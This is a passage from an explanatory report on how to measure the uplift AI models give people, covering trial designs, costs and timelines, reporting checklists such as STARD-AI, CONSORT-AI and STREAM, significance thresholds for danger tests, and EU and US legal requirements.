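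A no-AI group may become less informative as people get out of practice at working without AI. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who now work without AI are significantly slower than engineers were before language models, and gives the example of a task that took eight hours in 2024 and would take 20 now. An engineer who finishes it in four hours with AI is five times as fast as one working without AI now, but only twice as fast as the 2024 baseline.

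### Comparing an old model with a new one

Researchers can avoid the no-AI group by giving everyone a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of their own active time for the same task, making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

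This design solves many of the problems that spoiled the earlier trial. Nobody has to give up AI, and participants can't hold back the tasks on which it would help most. The researchers can measure how fast the program runs, so they don't depend on how productive anyone felt. They also count only active human time, which excludes the hours an agent works by itself.

The speed-up applies to one task and one level of performance. If progress slows after the easy improvements, people with the better model might reach a modest target only slightly sooner but a difficult one many hours sooner. The pilot also can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

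For a release decision, the relevant comparison is often with an older model, because attackers can already use it. But small increases can add up to a large one. If each of six releases makes an attacker 1.3 times as productive as the one before, each comparison shows a modest increase, yet the last model makes the attacker almost five times as productive as the model that preceded the series. One of Paskov and colleagues' practitioners called this a "boiling frog" problem. Including the same old model in every trial would show the total increase, for as long as its developer keeps it running.

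### What trials cost and how long they take

The Active Site trial of novices in a biology laboratory cost $1.9 million. Righetti notes in a METR article that benchmarks can cost as much, with LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million. A developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but models now tend to outscore experts on a new biology benchmark within months, which shortens its useful life.

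The trial cost about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants. At that rate, a trial with 860 people would cost almost $11 million. The real figure would probably be lower, since Righetti says most of the costs are fixed. He considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year.

Simpler tests cost much less. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes giving engineers the latest AI and a set of 50 software tasks that take about an hour each, for roughly $10,000 per new model. The time needed without AI would be estimated, which avoids having to find people willing to work without it. Any error in the estimate directly affects the result, but it matters less when comparing models on the same tasks.

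Time for these studies is harder to find than money. Companies typically plan to release a model between a few days and a few weeks after training ends. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days of testing before its release. The laboratory phase of the Active Site trial alone lasted eight weeks, and companies launched four new frontier models in that time.

Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, independently of model releases, and using the results to calibrate the benchmarks that companies run on every model. Each trial could test several models at once, and AI companies could share the cost or government institutes could run it. If novices gained little from models that scored around 50% on a virology benchmark, a company would have some evidence that a new model with a similar score would also help novices little.

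New models usually score higher than those in the latest trial, so the company would be guessing how uplift rises beyond the scores anyone has tested. Two trials a year with three models each would provide only six data points. A benchmark on which every new model scores near the top also can't distinguish a slightly better model from a much more dangerous one.

Trial results also arrive months after a model's release. If trials start every six months, the next one begins three months after release on average. Eight weeks of laboratory work brings the delay to about five months, or eight at worst, not counting analysis. Righetti accepts this delay for models that run only on the developer's own servers, if misuse is unlikely in the meantime, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if the trial finds a problem. Safeguards take months to build, so he advises developers to have them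 ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

He acknowledges that the proposal doesn't work for releases that can't be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, whatever a later trial finds, so the trial has to come first. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights only after seeing the results, but it would give up several months' lead over competitors who did not wait.

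## What reporting standards require

Readers can judge a benchmark score or a trial result only if the researchers report how they got it. A reporting standard lists what to disclose, such as how researchers chose their cases and how many they never checked. It makes bias visible but does not remove it. For example, in the heart-scan study that Pavlou and colleagues describe, readers can correct the sensitivity from 98% to 65% if the paper reports how many patients with each scan result went unchecked, but not from the 98% alone.

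### Complete reporting is not good design

The main checklist for reporting studies of medical tests is STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), which dates from 2003. Reviewers use QUADAS to judge how likely a study's design is to have distorted its results. People often confuse the two. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* says that reporting guidelines are "neither design nor quality appraisal tools" and refers readers to QUADAS for appraising studies.

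Researchers who compare very sick patients with healthy volunteers meet STARD's requirements on participants if they describe both groups fully, but a reviewer using QUADAS should still rate the study as having a high risk of bias.

*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is the latest version of QUADAS. Reviewers first describe the ideal trial for their question, then look for bias in four areas: the participants, the index test, the target condition and the analysis. They judge each estimate of accuracy separately, because one study can contain both strong and weak ones. Bean and colleagues' trial, though not a diagnostic study, also contains stronger and weaker comparisons, because they preregistered the one between chatbot users and the control group but not the one between chatbot users and the chatbots alone.

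### STARD-AI, item by item

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) updated the original list to 30 items. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) extended it to 40 after a consultation with more than 240 people. Fourteen items are new and four are revised. The table applies the most relevant ones to a test of a medical chatbot.

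| STARD-AI items | What researchers report | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 15d | The intended use, the intended user and the expertise that user needs | A chatbot for the public, tested on prompts written by doctors |
| 7–10 | Which cases were eligible, and how, where and when researchers found them | Ambiguous cases left out |
| 12, 16 | Who labeled the data, and what the reference standard was and why | A language-model judge in place of doctors |
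| 17b | Whether those who established the truth knew the test's result | Graders who saw the chatbot's verdict first |
| 19, 20 | How researchers handled indeterminate and missing results | Refusals or disputed answers dropped from the score |
| 24 | A diagram of how many cases reached each stage | Cases that nobody checked |
| 28 | Whether the condition is as common in the data as among intended users | A test set in which half the cases are emergencies |

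Item 7 now covers exclusions of data as well as of people. This matters for AI because a developer can drop a thousand awkward prompts without excluding any participants.

Item 28, which is new, comes close to addressing spectrum bias, but it concerns how common the condition is. A test set can have the right share of emergencies and still describe every one in complete, well-organized sentences. Researchers testing a chatbot would also need to report how much information each message contains and how that compares with real messages, as Kim and colleagues did for coding requests.

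Researchers can also satisfy an item by stating that they don't have the information it asks for. *AUDIT-AI*, the plan for a study of software that detects AI-written text, includes an entry on how developers built and trained the detectors, which says that the vendors do not disclose this. Outside researchers who test a commercial chatbot will often have to write the same.

The most important limit is that no item requires testing the system with its intended users, although item 15d covers who they are. A developer could therefore complete all 40 items for a chatbot that no member of the public has tried.

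### Reporting on the people who use a system

Two other medical checklists cover users. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is for the first small studies in which an AI system affects the care of real patients. Researchers report how they recruited the users, what training the users had, how often they used the system, and when and why they did not follow its advice. They also report errors by the system or its users, and whether users got better with practice.

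Agreement rates come close to measuring reliance, but they can mislead. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and doctors follow its advice in 90. They may have followed all the right advice and none of the wrong, or all 10 pieces of wrong advice and only 80 of the 90 pieces of right advice. To tell these apart, researchers have to report agreement separately for right and wrong advice. DECIDE-AI has no item on users' trust in the system. One was considered but left out because there was no accepted way to measure trust.

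DECIDE-AI treats a comparison group as optional in early-stage studies, so a study that follows it may not measure uplift. It also has an item on how users learn, but researchers who did not study this can meet the item by saying so and giving a reason.

CONSORT-AI, published as *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, covers the later stage, the randomized trial. It adds 14 items to the general checklist for trials, including the skills and instructions that users need, the setting, and how people handle the system's inputs and outputs. In Goh and colleagues' trial, for example, only the researchers had refined their prompt. A reader who didn't know this would probably blame the doctors too much for the gap between the model's score alone and their scores when using it.

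### Whether checklists change anything

Reporting improved slowly after STARD appeared in 2003. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which later papers reported 1.4 more STARD items on average (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2), and they call the situation "far from optimal".

Some journals then required authors to use the STARD checklist, including *Radiology* in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023) compared that journal's papers from 2015 and 2019 in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use*. The same group's earlier paper, *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy* (2022), studied a journal that only encouraged authors to use STARD. *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* covers heart imaging before and after the original checklist.

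| Papers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *Radiology*, checklist mandatory | 18.0 of 29 items (median) | 19.5 of 29 |
| *European Radiology*, checklist encouraged | 15.1 of 29 items (mean) | 16.3 of 29 |
| Heart MRI | 65.3% of items | 74.1% |
| Heart CT | 61.6% of items | 79.0% |
| Heart SPECT | 71.9% of items | 71.5% |

The mean gain in *Radiology* was 2.2 items, compared with 1.2 in *European Radiology*. Making the checklist mandatory may therefore have added about one item, although two journals are weak evidence for that estimate. None of these comparisons can separate the checklist's effect from a general improvement in research. In the heart-imaging papers, good reporting was more strongly associated with a journal's prestige than with whether the journal mentioned STARD to its authors.

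Which items improved matters more than the total. The share of *Radiology* papers with a participant flow diagram rose from 38% to 96%, and the share stating whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series rose from 56% to 93%. Both changes help readers look for verification or spectrum bias. But only 22% of the 2019 papers explained how the researchers handled missing data, down from 31%, and the share explaining how they handled indeterminate results fell from 28% to 22%. With 39 papers in one year and 27 in the other, those declines could easily be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. Only 11% of the 2019 papers included the basic table of test results against the reference standard.

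Reporting standards may do less to improve a study if researchers fill in the checklist after the study is over. They can still draw a flow diagram then, but it is too late to choose the sample size. One team's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for an AI test that analyzes sound, gives a page location for most items but leaves nine entries blank, including the planned sample size, the analysis of errors and bias, and the study's registration.

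The blanks are still useful because they show a reviewer what to ask about. Good reporting also doesn't depend on the form. In the years after CONSORT-AI appeared, 65 randomized trials of medical AI met a median of 90% of its items, though only ten teams mentioned using it. The teams often left out details such as the version of the algorithm. Without it, a reader can't know which system was tested.

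### STREAM and the tests of dangerous knowledge

AI developers publish their safety tests in model reports, also called system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of 28 criteria for the parts of those reports that cover chemical and biological benchmarks. To meet them, developers state, for example, how many questions a test had, which safeguards were on, how graders scored the answers and what score would have ruled out a danger. Developers can leave out details that could help an attacker and have an independent body, such as a government AI institute, confirm them.

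*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. The best-documented o3 test at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, and the best for Opus 4 met 11 of 23. No Gemini test met more than 5 of 19.

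For each of 16 criteria, at least one report fully or partly met the requirement, so developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report met any of the other seven. None included a sample question, fully described how testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or specified what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The scoring took judgment, and all three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

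Two examples from Reed and colleagues show how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one answer, which suggests no progress. On the harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test than the model had.

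Those human scores come from people working without the model. STREAM's criteria do not cover trials in which people use the model, although an appendix offers preliminary advice on such trials. A developer could therefore meet every criterion while reporting the model's score alone and the unaided human score, and readers would still not know how people score with the model's help or how large the uplift is.

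### The 33 guidelines for trials, and the 0.005 threshold

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) fills that gap with 33 guidelines for trials with people. Among other things, researchers should specify the main outcome in advance, track who actually used the AI, keep graders from knowing which group an answer came from, and disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing.

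They should also be able to state the result in one sentence that names the population, the task, the comparison, the effect and the period. For the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, it might read, "Over eight weeks, novices around Boston with access to mid-2025 models completed three core tasks at 0.79 times the rate of those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62)." This detail makes it much harder to misreport the result as "AI does not help novices make viruses".

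The first guideline, a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, is the most debatable. A result counts as strong evidence only if chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 0.5% of the time. The reasoning is that the field is young, researchers have many ways to analyze their data, and an early false result could set a bad precedent.

The downside of this strictness in tests for danger depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose researchers test 1,000 models, of which 100 double attackers' success rate from 5% to 10% and 900 have no effect. Each trial has 430 people per group.

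| | 5% threshold | 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless models wrongly flagged as dangerous | 23 | 2 |

The stricter threshold avoids about 20 false alarms but misses 30 more dangerous models. It is the better choice only if a false alarm is at least one and a half times as bad as a missed dangerous model, and for biological weapons the miss is surely worse. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the stricter threshold would miss 3 more of them and avoid about 22 false alarms. The usual threshold would then be better if missing a dangerous model were more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm, which it probably is.

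A larger trial could keep the strict threshold without the extra misses, but the 600 additional participants would cost more than $7 million at the Active Site trial's cost per person.

The guidelines allow researchers to use a looser threshold for replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. Researchers should describe evidence as weaker or stronger instead of sorting it into "significant" and "nonsignificant". Under guideline 21, they should also report all harms in each group, not only the statistically significant ones, and treat a higher dropout rate in one group as a possible sign of harm. A safety team that followed guideline 21 but applied the first guideline mechanically could report a worrying result and then dismiss it.

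The guidelines suggest equivalence testing as a better way to support a claim that a model is safe. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes effects that large. A small trial therefore can't establish safety merely by failing to detect an effect. If a doubling of success is the limit, Hong and colleagues' trial did not show safety, because its interval extends to 2.62.

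No one has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines improves studies, and *Principles and Guidelines* advises against using the guidelines for policy decisions before expert review and pilot testing.

### Reading one 2026 evaluation with STARD-AI

Reflection AI's report on its Beam model includes both a benchmark score and a small trial, so the benchmark can serve as the index test and the trial as the reference standard. Beam scored 52% on the benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, and Kimi K3 scored about 51%. In the trial, novices used either model to plan the recreation of a dangerous virus.

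| STARD-AI items | What a reader can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user (15d) | The trial enrolled novices | What a trained biologist would gain |
| Eligibility of data (7) | The score covers text questions | How well the model would interpret a photograph of a failed experiment |
| Reference standard (16) | The trial measured written plans | Whether anyone could carry out a plan in a laboratory |
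| Indeterminate results (19) | A refusal counted as a wrong answer | How much the model knows but declined to say |
| Results against the reference standard (30) | Two models with similar benchmark scores averaged 0.4 and 6.6 points in the trial | How novices' results change as benchmark scores rise |
| Precision (31) | Each model had ten users | How often a novice would do well, except within very wide limits |

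Readers can interpret a score better when a report discloses how it treats refusals. Suppose Beam refused 20% of the questions and its 52% score counts those refusals as wrong. It would then have answered 65% of the other questions correctly, and without refusals it could have scored anywhere from 52% to 72%. A reader who isn't told the scoring rule and the number of refusals can't work this out, and may take 52% as the most Beam could have scored.

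A reader checking the trial against STARD-AI would miss its most serious weakness, which is that it had no group with only the internet. STARD-AI has no item for such a group because studies of diagnostic accuracy don't need one. The reader would need CONSORT-AI or the 33 guidelines to notice the problem, so developers have good reason to report a benchmark and a trial under separate standards.

### What the law requires

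The main rules for general-purpose AI do not require trials with people. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them using standardized, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists human uplift studies, question sets, benchmarks and red-teaming as examples of suitable methods. A company can therefore use a benchmark instead of a trial with people if it can defend that choice as appropriate to the risk.

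The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring. Companies must design systems for these uses so that people can oversee them and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. Testing under real-world conditions is optional, so a company can meet the design rule without measuring how many errors its human reviewers catch. California's 2025 law on frontier AI mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks, but they can decide whether those assessments include human participants.

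Medical device law comes closest to requiring evidence from users, because regulators generally expect manufacturers to show that intended users can operate a device safely. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker states. A company that sells a symptom checker may have to test it with patients, while a company whose general chatbot answers the same questions may not, even if far more people ask the chatbot about their symptoms.
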